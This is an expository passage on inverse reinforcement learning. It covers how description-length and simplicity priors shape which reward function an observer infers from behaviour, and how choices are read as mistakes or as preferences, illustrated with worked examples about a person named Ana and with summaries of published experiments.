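No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so working methods use more limited codes whose lengths are easy to calculate. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of an object's shortest programs differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. The constant is no larger than the length of a translator, because a program in one language will run in the other if a translator is placed before it.

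### Two-part codes

To describe somebody's behaviour with the help of a reward function, an observer first writes down the reward function R and then the record D, in a code that takes advantage of R. The total length is

L(R) + L(D | R).

Grünwald explains that when a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, there is only one reasonable choice for the second part, −log₂ P(D | R). A choice with a probability of 1/2 then costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. (The next section looks at what this implies about mistakes.)

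For example, the observer at Ana's canteen considered three possible differences between her rewards for soup and salad. Suppose the observer writes "no difference" as 0, "soup is better by 1" as 10, and "salad is better by 1" as 11. None of these codewords is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where the description of the reward ends and the record begins. The table gives the number of bits for a record of four lunches, three of them soup, and for one of eight lunches, six of them soup.

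| Soup minus salad | Reward | Four lunches | Total | Eight lunches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 9.00 |
| +1 | 2 | 3.25 | 5.25 | 6.50 | 8.50 |
| −1 | 2 | 6.14 | 8.14 | 12.27 | 14.27 |

After four lunches, the shortest explanation is that Ana has no preference. After eight, a preference for soup shortens the record of her lunches by 1.5 bits, which is more than the one extra bit needed to state the preference.

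### The equivalence

Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive two-part codes from Bayes' rule. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides of the rule gives

−log₂ P(R | D) = −log₂ P(D | R) − log₂ P(R) + log₂ P(D).

The first term on the right is L(D | R). If the prior is P(R) = c × 2^(−L(R)), the second term is L(R) − log₂ c. Neither c nor P(D) depends on the reward function, so

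−log₂ P(R | D) = L(R) + L(D | R) + constant.

The reward function with the shortest total description therefore has the highest posterior probability, and the difference between two totals gives the posterior odds. After four lunches, the total for "no difference" is 0.25 bits shorter than the total for a preference for soup, so "no difference" is 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19 times as probable. Bayes' rule with priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gives the same ratio, with posteriors of 0.51 and 0.43.

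Conversely, any prior over a list of reward functions defines a code in which R takes about −log₂ P(R) bits. The observer who thought most people don't care what they have for lunch, with priors of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, was using a code with lengths of 3.3, 0.3 and 3.3 bits. Every such prior is a simplicity prior in some code, so an appeal to simplicity adds something only if there is an independent reason for choosing that code. Grünwald regards this as the weak point of two-part codes, since the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Rissanen's early answer was to choose the code that minimises the worst-case total length.

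One attraction of MDL, according to Grünwald, is that it makes sense even when the modeller knows that none of the hypotheses is true. This is probably the normal situation when modelling people, since a single number can't fully describe how someone feels about an outcome.

Vitányi and Li also study an idealised version that uses Kolmogorov complexity for both parts. It agrees with Bayes' rule only if the record looks random to somebody who knows the hypothesis. Suppose Ana alternates between soup and salad for 100 days. If she has no preference, the record has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and takes 100 bits to encode. If she prefers soup by 1, it takes about 117 bits, so Bayes' rule strongly favours indifference. But a short program can print "soup, salad" 50 times under either hypothesis, so in the idealised version the record takes almost the same few bits both times and no longer helps the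 observer choose between them. A sensible observer would add the hypothesis that Ana likes variety. Codes based on −log₂ P(D | R) match Bayes' rule exactly, and the rest of this section uses those.

### One winner or a whole distribution

Minimising description length selects a single reward function, whereas Bayes' rule keeps a probability for every one, even when both use the same prior. Suppose nine reward functions fit Ana's behaviour equally well. One has a 10-bit description and the other eight have 12-bit descriptions. The shortest has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰, four times that of any rival, but the eight rivals together have twice its weight, 8 × 2⁻¹² = 2⁻⁹. Suppose also that the 10-bit reward function favours the hill street after the café closes, while the other eight favour the river path. An observer who picks the shortest description sends Ana up the hill street, although the posterior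 probability that she would be better off on the river path is 2/3.

Vitányi and Li make the same point with a coin whose probability of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. If 1/3 is twice as likely to be the true value, it is the best single hypothesis, but the best prediction for the next toss is the weighted average, a 4/9 chance of heads.

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim defend choosing the most probable reward function over Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean. In their example, five states form a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other always leads to the left end. The expert always tries to move right. The learner knows that the three middle rewards are 0 and has to infer the other two. Planning for the posterior mean produced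 a policy that stays at the left end, while planning for the most probable reward function reproduced the expert's policy.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that the posterior mean gives the lowest expected regret, because the theorem concerns regret averaged over the posterior, not regret under each reward function in it. The example also favours the peak over the mean. Choi and Kim centred a Gaussian prior on each true reward but only allowed rewards between 0 and 1. Cutting off the Gaussians leaves their peaks at the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but moves their means far from them, to about 0.47 and 0.54.

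Larger tests compared the two approaches on four problems, using grids of 576 and 1,024 squares. Choosing the most probable reward lost less value than averaging samples on all four problems when the learner used the Gaussian prior that had generated the rewards, and on three of the four with a uniform prior. Some of the difference may come from the difficulty of sampling in so many dimensions, but in practice the most probable reward can still be the better choice when it is easy to find and the average is hard to compute.

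### Ties that only the language can break

Suppose one code has a short word for coffee but spells out "hill street", and another code does the reverse. In the first, "Ana loves coffee" takes 5 bits and "Ana loves hills" takes 12. In the second, the lengths are swapped. An observer using the first code starts with odds of 128 to 1 in favour of coffee, and one using the second starts with the same odds in favour of hills.

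As with any other prior, these observers will converge given enough data if the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. Grünwald warns that with small samples the choice may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. But when two reward functions predict the same behaviour, no amount of data will make the observers converge, and a change of language can permanently reverse the ranking. The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing languages only up to a constant. If that constant is 100 bits, which is short for a translator, a change of language could multiply the odds between two reward functions by 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

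Potential shaping changes rewards without changing behaviour, but it usually changes the description length of the reward function. For example, a code might use one bit to mark whether a reward is zero and, if it isn't, five more to specify a whole number between −16 and 16. All the reward functions in the table predict that Ana, with β = 1, climbs the hill on 88 mornings in 100.

| Hill, river, coffee | Bits | Best route after the café closes |
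|---|---|---|
| −1, 6, 10 (the true rewards) | 18 | River |
| 8, 6, 0 (the shaped rewards R′) | 13 | Hill |
| 0, 7, 10 | 13 | River |
| 2, 0, 0 | 8 | Hill |
| 0, −2, 0 | 8 | Hill |

Under the corresponding simplicity prior, each of the two 8-bit reward functions is 1,024 times as probable as the true one, however long the observer watches. One describes somebody who only likes hills, and the other describes somebody who only dislikes the river. Under either one, Ana would go over the hill after the café closes, with a regret of 7.

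Simplicity can also help choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well, if the description has to cover many environments. "Hill −1, river 6, coffee 10" describes Ana's reward in every town. The shaped alternative takes longer to state because it has to give one reward to hill streets that lead to a café and another to those that don't.

But a compact reward function can still transfer poorly to a changed environment. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) used the maximum-entropy method to infer a reward function from demonstrations of reaching a recharging tile while avoiding lava. The inferred function had only three features, for lava, recharging tiles and being wet. On the original grid, the path with the highest reward avoided the lava. After the researchers removed one recharging tile, the path with the highest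 reward went through the lava.

### Knowledge that has nothing to do with length

"Ana likes coffee" and "Ana likes sewage" have the same number of letters, but anyone who knows people would give them very different priors. Much useful background knowledge is similarly not reflected in length, including what Ramachandran and Amir built into their prior for dungeon games.

An observer can always express such knowledge as a code by giving short codewords to the reward functions that seem probable. But then the knowledge justifies the code, and a short description is not a further reason to believe that a reward function is correct.

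### Penalising large rewards

Practical methods usually replace program length with something easier to compute. For fully known policies, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* looks for rewards that sharply separate the observed policy from its alternatives. As The Gradient's introductory article on IRL, *Learning from humans*, explains, the method also subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of all rewards, and limits the size of each reward. The penalty tends to leave only a few states with non-zero rewards, and raising λ makes the estimated reward function simpler.

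Applied to Ana's three rewards, with limits of −10 and 10, the method maximises

x + 0.9z − y − λ(|x| + |y| + |z|),

where x, y and z are again her rewards for the hill, the river path and the coffee. If λ is below 0.9, the answer is x = 10, y = −10 and z = 10. If λ is between 0.9 and 1, the coffee drops out and the answer is (10, −10, 0). If λ is above 1, every reward is zero, which is the degenerate solution that Ng and Russell wanted to avoid. The coffee goes first only because Ana drinks it one step later, so discounting makes it count for less. In this case, the simplest non-zero explanation leaves out the thing she is walking towards.

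This penalty implies a Laplacian prior, under which the probability density of a reward r is proportional to exp(−|r|/b) for some scale b. Describing r then takes |r|/(b ln 2) bits plus a constant. With b = 1, this is about 1.44 bits for each unit of reward, so one reward of 10 adds as many bits as ten rewards of 1. The penalty therefore depends on the total size of the rewards, not on how many are non-zero.

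The exact zeros come as much from picking the peak of the posterior as from the Laplacian prior. The objective is piecewise linear, so its maximum lies at a corner, where some rewards are typically zero. A reward drawn from the prior is almost never exactly zero, and an average over the posterior wouldn't normally contain exact zeros either.

Other algorithms have other implicit priors. Choi and Kim showed that the maximum-entropy method and Ng and Russell's version for recorded trajectories, which has no such penalty, both correspond to a uniform prior. A method that maximises the margin between the expert's policy and all others corresponds to a Gaussian prior. To include all these methods, Choi and Kim had to widen "likelihood" to mean the exponential of any score for how well a reward function fits the behaviour.

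### Few changes and few features

People's wants also change over time. Letting the reward function change at every step makes the ambiguity much worse, because shaping can then use a different potential at each step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) assumes that the person gets a bonus for varied choices, and uses two kinds of simplicity to narrow down the reward sequences that reproduce the observed policy.

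One method looks for the sequence of reward functions with the fewest changes. It starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending the current period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, then starts a new period. Shehab and colleagues proved that this greedy procedure always finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid over 50 time steps, with rewards that changed at five random times. The agreement score below is 1 if the method finds all the periods exactly and averages 0 for random guesses. The results are averages over ten sets of rewards.

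| Trajectories | Changes found | Agreement with the true periods |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With too little data, the method found too few changes, never too many. Similarly, the observer in the canteen example adopts the simpler explanation until the record is long enough to justify a more complicated one. But eight million trajectories is far more than anybody could collect from a person. The method needs so many because it has to estimate the probability of each of five actions in each of 25 squares at each of 50 steps, and it allows a wide margin for error in every estimate.

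The other method looks for rewards built from few features. The learner writes the rewards for each time step as a column of a table. If every column is a mixture of the same two patterns, such as a liking for home and a liking for water, the table has rank 2. Finding the table with the lowest rank is very hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. This norm approximates the rank much as Ng and Russell's penalty approximates the number of non-zero rewards.

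They inferred the rewards on an open grid and then used them to plan on two altered grids, one with walls and one with "sticky" squares that usually hold the agent in place. The scores are log-likelihoods of the behaviour that is optimal for the true rewards, so higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Basis for predicting behaviour | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
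| Low-rank rewards | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| The old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with one constant reward function | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| An earlier method for drifting rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The low-rank rewards closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the true rewards on the grid with walls, and 73% on the sticky grid. On the grid with walls, both of the other IRL methods did worse than repeating the old policy. Preferring simple rewards worked well here for choosing among reward functions that explained the original behaviour equally well. But the experimenters had constructed the true rewards from exactly two features, and they gave the low-rank method the exact policy to learn from. The method for drifting rewards had to learn from far fewer demonstrations. The experiment shows that a simplicity bias can make rewards carry over to new environments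 when the true rewards are simple in the same sense.

### Few kinds of people

When a record comes from several people, an observer might prefer explanations with few distinct reward functions. A Dirichlet-process prior expresses this preference without fixing the number in advance. The first person's reward function is drawn from a base distribution. Each later person shares an existing reward function with probability proportional to the number of people who already have it, or gets a new draw with probability proportional to a concentration parameter α. This resembles a code that writes out each reward function once and then refers to it by a short label.

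α controls how strongly the prior favours few types. For 20 people, α = 1 gives an average of 3.6 distinct reward functions before any data, and α = 5 gives about 8.5. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, used α = 5 for 20 trajectories on a 10-by-10 grid with coloured objects. Half the trajectories came from experts who liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and half from experts with the opposite tastes. Their sampler converged on two types and assigned every trajectory to the correct one.

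It was much less successful at recovering the rewards. With every set of weights scaled to length 1, the distance between a true set and the nearest inferred one averaged 1.36. Identical sets would be 0 apart, and sets at right angles would be 1.41 apart. The researchers describe the important weights as accurately recovered, but an average distance this close to 1.41 suggests they were not.

Adding a third type, which liked black objects, lowered the score for sorting the trajectories from 1 to 0.58, and other values of α didn't improve it. The grid contained no blue objects, so the "blue-lovers" only avoided red, and many of their paths resembled those of the black-lovers. On another grid with all three colours, the score was 0.48, because the paths still overlapped and the sampler kept merging the two types. A prior that favours few reward functions tends to assign the same one to people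 who act alike, even when they want different things and would act differently elsewhere.

### Searching for a short task

All these methods assign numbers to situations, but some wants depend on the order of events, like wanting a different lunch from yesterday's. Vazquez-Chanlatte and co-authors have studied how to infer tasks, which are rules that classify a whole path as a success or a failure, equivalent to a reward of 1 or 0. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* gave equal prior weight to all tasks at which the demonstrator did at least as well as chance. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) allowed any prior and modelled the person as able to react to accidents. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) then made the prior depend on the length of the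 task's description.

Their example takes place on an 8-by-8 grid where wind pushes the agent downwards on one move in 32. The observer knows that the agent wants to reach a yellow recharging tile and avoid red lava. The agent slips into blue water, goes out of its way to visit a brown drying tile, and then heads towards the recharging tile. The detour makes sense if the agent must dry itself before recharging, but not if its task is only to recharge and avoid lava.

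The search represents tasks as deterministic finite automata. These are diagrams with a limited number of states, in which each colour the agent steps on leads from one state to another, and the final state determines whether the path was a success. The states act as a memory, for instance of whether the agent is still wet. The size of an automaton is the number of bits needed to list its states and transitions. Each task has an "energy",

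U = size + θ × surprise,

where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations under that task. The posterior is proportional to e^(−U), so the task with the lowest energy is the most probable.

This is a two-part code except for the units. Size is measured in bits, but surprise uses natural logarithms, so one unit of surprise equals 1.44 bits. With θ = 1, the value used in the experiments, each bit of the task's description counts as much as 1.44 bits of the demonstrations, so the preference for small automata is stronger than in an ordinary two-part code.

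There are infinitely many automata, so the algorithm, DISS, uses the surprising parts of the demonstrations to guide its search:

1. It picks a candidate task at random from the 20 smallest automata consistent with a list of paths labelled as successes or failures, favouring smaller ones. The list is empty at the start.
2. A planner works out how an agent with that task would probably behave, and the algorithm looks for places where a change in the value of the alternatives would make the demonstrations less surprising.
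3. The algorithm picks a path that branches off at one of these places and adds it to the list with the opposite of its current label.
4. It picks a new candidate that fits the longer list. If the new energy is lower, it keeps the change, and if the energy is higher, it sometimes keeps it anyway, to avoid getting stuck. Every ten rounds, it returns to one of the best lists so far.

In the example, the first candidate might be "recharge and avoid lava". Under this candidate, the agent's most surprising move is to leave the water without heading straight for the recharging tile. The direct path counts as a success under this candidate, so the algorithm relabels it as a failure. The next candidate must reject that path, and one of the smallest automata that does so contains the drying rule.

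In the first experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave the algorithm only the incomplete path with the slip and limited its search to tasks that included recharging and avoiding lava. It found a probable automaton with the drying rule in fewer than six rounds. In the second experiment, it received two complete paths, one with the slip and one without, and had to learn the whole task. It again found the drying rule, and after about 15 rounds it also learned that touching lava means failure.

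In both experiments, DISS found lower-energy tasks in far fewer rounds than trying automata in order of size or choosing branching points at random. It took 353 seconds in the first experiment, compared with 820 for trying automata in order and 464 for random branching. In the second, it took 542 seconds, compared with 617 for trying automata in order and 764 for random branching.

The researchers made the inference easier by fixing the agent's rationality in advance, removing the blank tiles from the paths and merging repeated colours. Even so, the automata the method found classified some paths differently from the true one. Many of the alternatives had exactly the same energy, because the grid and the 15-step planning horizon made them impossible to tell apart.

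Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that if a task includes avoiding lava but the grid contains none, no demonstration can reveal that part of the task. A preference for small automata then leads the observer to omit the lava rule systematically, because leaving it out shortens the description without making the demonstrations more surprising. The shortest explanation therefore describes an agent that doesn't mind lava. An observer can require the rule from the start, as the researchers did in their first experiment, but the rule then comes from the observer's knowledge rather than from the demonstrations or the preference for simplicity.

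## When is a surprising choice a mistake, and when is it a preference?

When a person makes an unexpected choice, an observer can treat it as a slip or change the inferred reward function to explain it. In a two-part code, treating the choice as a slip lengthens the description of the behaviour, while adding a clause to the reward function lengthens the description of that function. If slips are random, the observer can compare the two explanations by the total number of bits each requires.

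### Twenty trips across the city

Suppose Ana visits her sister 20 times. She cycles 18 times and takes the tram twice, on the only two days when it rains. One explanation is that she prefers cycling and slips 10% of the time. A choice with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.152 bits and one with a probability of 0.1 takes 3.32 bits, so the record takes

18 × 0.152 + 2 × 3.32 ≈ 9.4 bits.

Another explanation is that she prefers cycling in dry weather and the tram in the rain, and makes a mistake 1% of the time. Every choice then has a probability of 0.99, and the whole record takes about 0.3 bits to encode. The longer reward function gives the shorter total description if the clause about rain adds less than about 9 bits.

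After 200 trips with the same pattern, the two records take 94 and 3 bits, so the clause is worth adding if it takes less than about 91 bits. The clause is no longer than before, but it now explains ten times as many tram rides. A 30-bit clause would not be worth adding after 20 trips, but would be after about 66. An observer who prefers short descriptions therefore treats real but rare preferences as noise when there is little data, and recognises them when there is more.

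More data don't justify a wrong clause. If Ana takes the tram on one day in ten whatever the weather, the clause about rain makes the record of 200 trips about 42 bits longer.

The length of the clause also protects the observer from coincidences. There are 190 ways to pick two days out of 20, so a circumstance that holds on two random days has a 1 in 190 chance of matching both tram rides. An observer who checks 190 such circumstances, from rain to the colour of Ana's scarf, will find one accidental match on average. Naming one circumstance out of 190 takes 7.6 bits, which uses up most of the bits the clause saves.

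### Should every slip cost the same?

In this example, every slip has the same probability, no matter how much Ana loses by it. Under the Boltzmann formula, worse mistakes are less probable and so take more bits. With two options and β = 1, a choice that loses 2 units of value takes 3.1 bits, one that loses 5 takes 7.2, and one that loses 10 takes 14.4. An observer who uses this formula will add a clause sooner when the choice would have been a larger mistake.

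Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out an argument for the Boltzmann formula, and this argument goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. It assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. For any actions a, b and c, the probability ratio of a to b times that of b to c must equal that of a to c, so adding differences in value must multiply the probability ratios. If better actions are also more probable, only an exponential function does this.

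A fixed slip rate breaks the rule that adding an option doesn't change how often someone chooses one existing option relative to another. Suppose tea is worth 6 to Ana and juice 5, and 10% of the time she slips and picks at random from the drinks that aren't her favourite. She chooses tea nine times as often as juice. If the café adds coffee, worth 8, choosing either tea or juice is now a slip, so she chooses them equally often. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she chooses tea 2.7 times as often as juice with or without coffee on the menu.

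An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula can infer a preference that doesn't exist when some options are near-duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. If a person treats them as one option and picks each meaning half the time, an observer who counts 11 options will infer that she values the eleventh response 2.3/β more than each paraphrase. To fix this, Pitis proposes a model in which people first choose a group of similar options and then choose one option within it.

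The two kinds of error can also be combined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. With two options, every choice has a probability of at least 5%, so encoding a single choice takes at most about 4.3 bits. One press of the wrong button is therefore not enough to force the observer to infer a preference, though repeated presses can be.

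### Careless or nearly indifferent?

Pitis points out that doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged, so choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. If Ana has soup on three days out of four, the product of β and the difference between her rewards for soup and salad is about 1.1. The difference could be 1.1, with β equal to 1, or it could be 11, with β equal to 0.1. In the second case, she cares ten times as much about which she eats but chooses much less carefully.

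A prior on the size of rewards is therefore also a prior on how rational the person looks, even if the observer has no explicit view about their rationality. An observer who expects reward differences of about 1 will conclude that β is near 1, and one who expects differences of about 10 will conclude that it is near 0.1. The second observer will also think that Ana loses ten times as much reward each time she chooses salad.

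*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that fixing β would settle the scale of the reward, but the observer needs a value for β. According to the survey of human feedback, estimating it requires a calibration reward function, which means the observer must already know what the person wants in at least some cases.

Penalties on large rewards, such as the Laplacian prior in the previous section, make the problem worse if β is free. Halving the rewards and doubling β reduces the penalty without changing the likelihood. An observer who looks for the most probable explanation and has no prior on β will therefore keep shrinking the rewards towards zero and raising β without limit, and so infer that the person has very weak preferences but almost never makes mistakes in pursuing them.

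This doesn't matter when choosing Ana's lunch, because soup is better at any scale, but it does when comparing people. Suppose Ana chooses soup 73% of the time, her colleague Ben chooses it 95% of the time, and there is one bowl left. If both have β = 1, Ben's preference is three times as strong as Ana's, which is a reason to give him the soup. But if they like soup equally, Ben's β must be three times as high as Ana's, and he is only better at picking what he likes.

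### Agents and devices

Both explanations of Ana's trips used a slip rate chosen to fit the record, and the totals didn't include the bits needed to state that rate. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) avoids this problem by averaging over all slip rates. The paper's broader aim is to calculate the probability that a system is an "agent", which pursues a goal, rather than a "device", which only responds to its inputs.

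The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description of what it does.

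In their model, an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They give every ε between 0 and 1 equal prior weight and integrate it out exactly. With two options, one of them better, a record of T choices with k slips takes

log₂(T + 1) + log₂ C(T, k) bits,

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k slips among T choices. The first term is the cost of stating how many slips there were, and the second is the cost of stating which choices they were. With more options, each slip also takes the logarithm of the number of wrong actions, and each correct choice the logarithm of the number of equally good ones.

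For Ana's 20 trips, the explanation with two slips now takes 4.4 + 7.6 = 12 bits, and the one with the rain clause takes 4.4. The clause therefore saves 7.6 bits instead of 9.1, which is exactly the number of bits needed to name one circumstance out of 190. After 200 trips it saves 90.4 bits, so the correction hardly matters.

Because of the equal weighting, "Ana prefers cycling and slipped twice" and "Ana prefers the tram and slipped 18 times" take the same number of bits, since C(20, 2) = C(20, 18). To conclude that she likes what she usually does, an observer must assume in advance that people slip less than half the time. With four actions, as in the experiments below, the tie disappears because each slip takes an extra 1.6 bits to specify which of the three wrong actions it was.

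Orseau and colleagues then build two mixtures. The agent mixture is the average probability of the record over all goals, and the device mixture is its average probability over all mechanical rules, each weighted by a prior. With equal priors for the two mixtures,

P(agent | record) = agent mixture / (agent mixture + device mixture).

### A simplicity prior over goals

One proposal is to set the weights with a simplicity prior over both reward functions and devices. However, a general programming language can express a planner, so "run this planner with that goal" is also a device. Its description is longer than the goal's by at most the fixed length of the planner, which limits how strongly any record of behaviour can favour agents over devices.

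Orseau and colleagues therefore consider the speed prior, which also penalises computing time and so makes devices that plan improbable. But this comparison doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal with an ℓ-bit description a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ).

Each bit used to describe a goal must then save at least two bits in describing the data. For Ana's 20 trips, the clause about rain would have to take less than 3.8 bits instead of 7.6. The factor of two is only an example and isn't derived from anything, but it changes which choices count as mistakes.

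### The grid-world tests

The experiments are simpler than the theory and don't test the simplicity prior. A triangle moves in four directions on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contains four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead. That makes 24 contexts, and the device mixture learns the probabilities of the four moves separately in each. The table gives the length of each record, converted to bits.

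| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | 0.00 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 29 | 66 | 0.00 |
| Changing goal on the way | 93 | 44 | 1.00 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | 0.08 |

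The detour to the blue balloon still looks purposeful, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction leads there. The random walk has no good explanation. Encoding a hundred random moves in four directions takes 200 bits, and both mixtures need slightly more.

The case in which the triangle changes its goal is the most relevant for telling mistakes from preferences. If the triangle can have only one goal, many of its moves count as mistakes, and describing its moves takes 133 bits when it is modelled as an agent, which is worse than the 93 bits needed when it is modelled as a device. Orseau and colleagues then allow the goal to change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the agent description falls to 44 bits. The same moves can therefore look like a series of mistakes, a mechanical habit or a change of mind, depending on which hypotheses the observer includes.

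The wall-follower's result also depends on which goals are listed. Avoiding walls, which might be its goal, isn't on the list, so its 66 bits show only that no balloon explains its path. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) objects that the method has been tried only in small grid worlds. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the fixed slip rate with a maximum-entropy model of behaviour, partly so that neural networks can search larger classes of goals.

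### Habits instead of goals

People also do many things out of habit. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents people's routines as short computer programs. A language model is told to write concise candidate programs in Python, and the method uses Bayes' rule to update each program's probability from the observed actions. As with Orseau and colleagues' agents, the predicted action has probability 1 − ε and the other actions share ε.

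Ten people acted out scripts on a grid, such as "patrol clockwise". The programs predicted their next moves about as accurately as human observers did, and better than a method that infers goals and beliefs. Human observers were still much better at anticipating some tasks, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The experiment also favoured script-based explanations, because the experimenters had told the participants to follow scripts. Because a script contains no rewards, an observer who has inferred Ana's script can predict her route but can't tell whether another route would suit her better.

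A more basic objection to separating agents from devices is that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best behaviour for some combination of goal and environment. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove this in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They doubt that agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, although McGregor also co-wrote *Agents and Devices* (credited there as McGill). A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), gives the trivial case of a system that believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does, but suggests that such explanations are rarely useful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Orseau and colleagues largely agree. They call their probability that a system is an agent subjective, because it depends on the observer's biases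 and background knowledge.

### People who are still learning

In the models so far, slips occur at a steady rate. But someone who has just moved to a city doesn't yet know what she likes, so she makes most of her mistakes in the first few weeks, and her early choices are neither slips nor settled preferences.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a person who is still learning the values of her options. She sees her rewards, but the observer sees only her actions. A "no-regret" learner's average regret per choice falls to zero over time. A "Boltzmann" learner follows the Boltzmann formula using her current estimates of the values, which converge to the true ones, and the observer knows her β.

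| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| Her eventual choice probabilities | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The full reward function, up to a constant | Impossible | Possible |

The observer can find a no-regret learner's best action by assuming that she prefers whichever action she took last. These guesses become correct as she stops making mistakes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one situation, the observer's total regret exceeds hers by at most 1.

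The proof that the rest is impossible uses the example of a person who takes the same action every day. She would have no regret whether she strongly preferred that action or was completely indifferent, so any estimate of her rewards must stay wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case.

A Boltzmann learner keeps trying every action. The observer can estimate how the actions' rewards differ by taking the logarithm of how frequently she chooses each one and dividing by β. Choices based on her poor early estimates make up a shrinking share of the record. If her average error after t choices falls in proportion to 1/√t, the observer's error falls almost as fast.

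The guarantee is weak for rarely chosen actions, because the error bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest one. With two options and β = 1, an action 5 units worse than the other has a probability of 0.7%, which multiplies the bound by about 150. An accurate reward function also identifies the best action, so the conjectures in the table are really about guarantees without this factor. In environments with several states, the observer recovers action values only up to a constant for each state, which leaves potential shaping unresolved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner doesn't capture people's limited rationality.

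### Knowing how somebody learns

An observer who knows the learner's method can do much better. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies learners who try several options in turn and drop one when it is clearly worse than the best. The number of tries before they drop it shows how much worse it is. For rewards between 0 and 1 and 100,000 rounds, dropping an option after 1,000 tries implies a gap of about 0.30, and after 4,000 tries a gap of about 0.15.

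Some sensible methods leave no such clues. For example, a learner can try options at random for a fixed period and then stick with the best. Its regret per choice also falls to zero, but the length of the trial period doesn't depend on the rewards, so it reveals nothing about the gaps between them. Guo and colleagues also proved that, whatever the method, an observer's error in estimating an option's reward can't in general fall faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner tries that option. An efficient learner rarely tries poor options, so it gives the observer little information about them.

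*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers rewards from how a learner's policy changes between updates, instead of from the policy itself. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) infers what the learner currently believes about the rewards instead of the true rewards. If Ana had one bad meal at a good restaurant, the observer would recover her low opinion of it. The method infers her beliefs from the probabilities of her choices and from how uncertain she should be given the number of times she has tried each option. It works only while she is still exploring, because once she almost always chooses the same option, a tiny error in a probability becomes a large error in the inferred belief.

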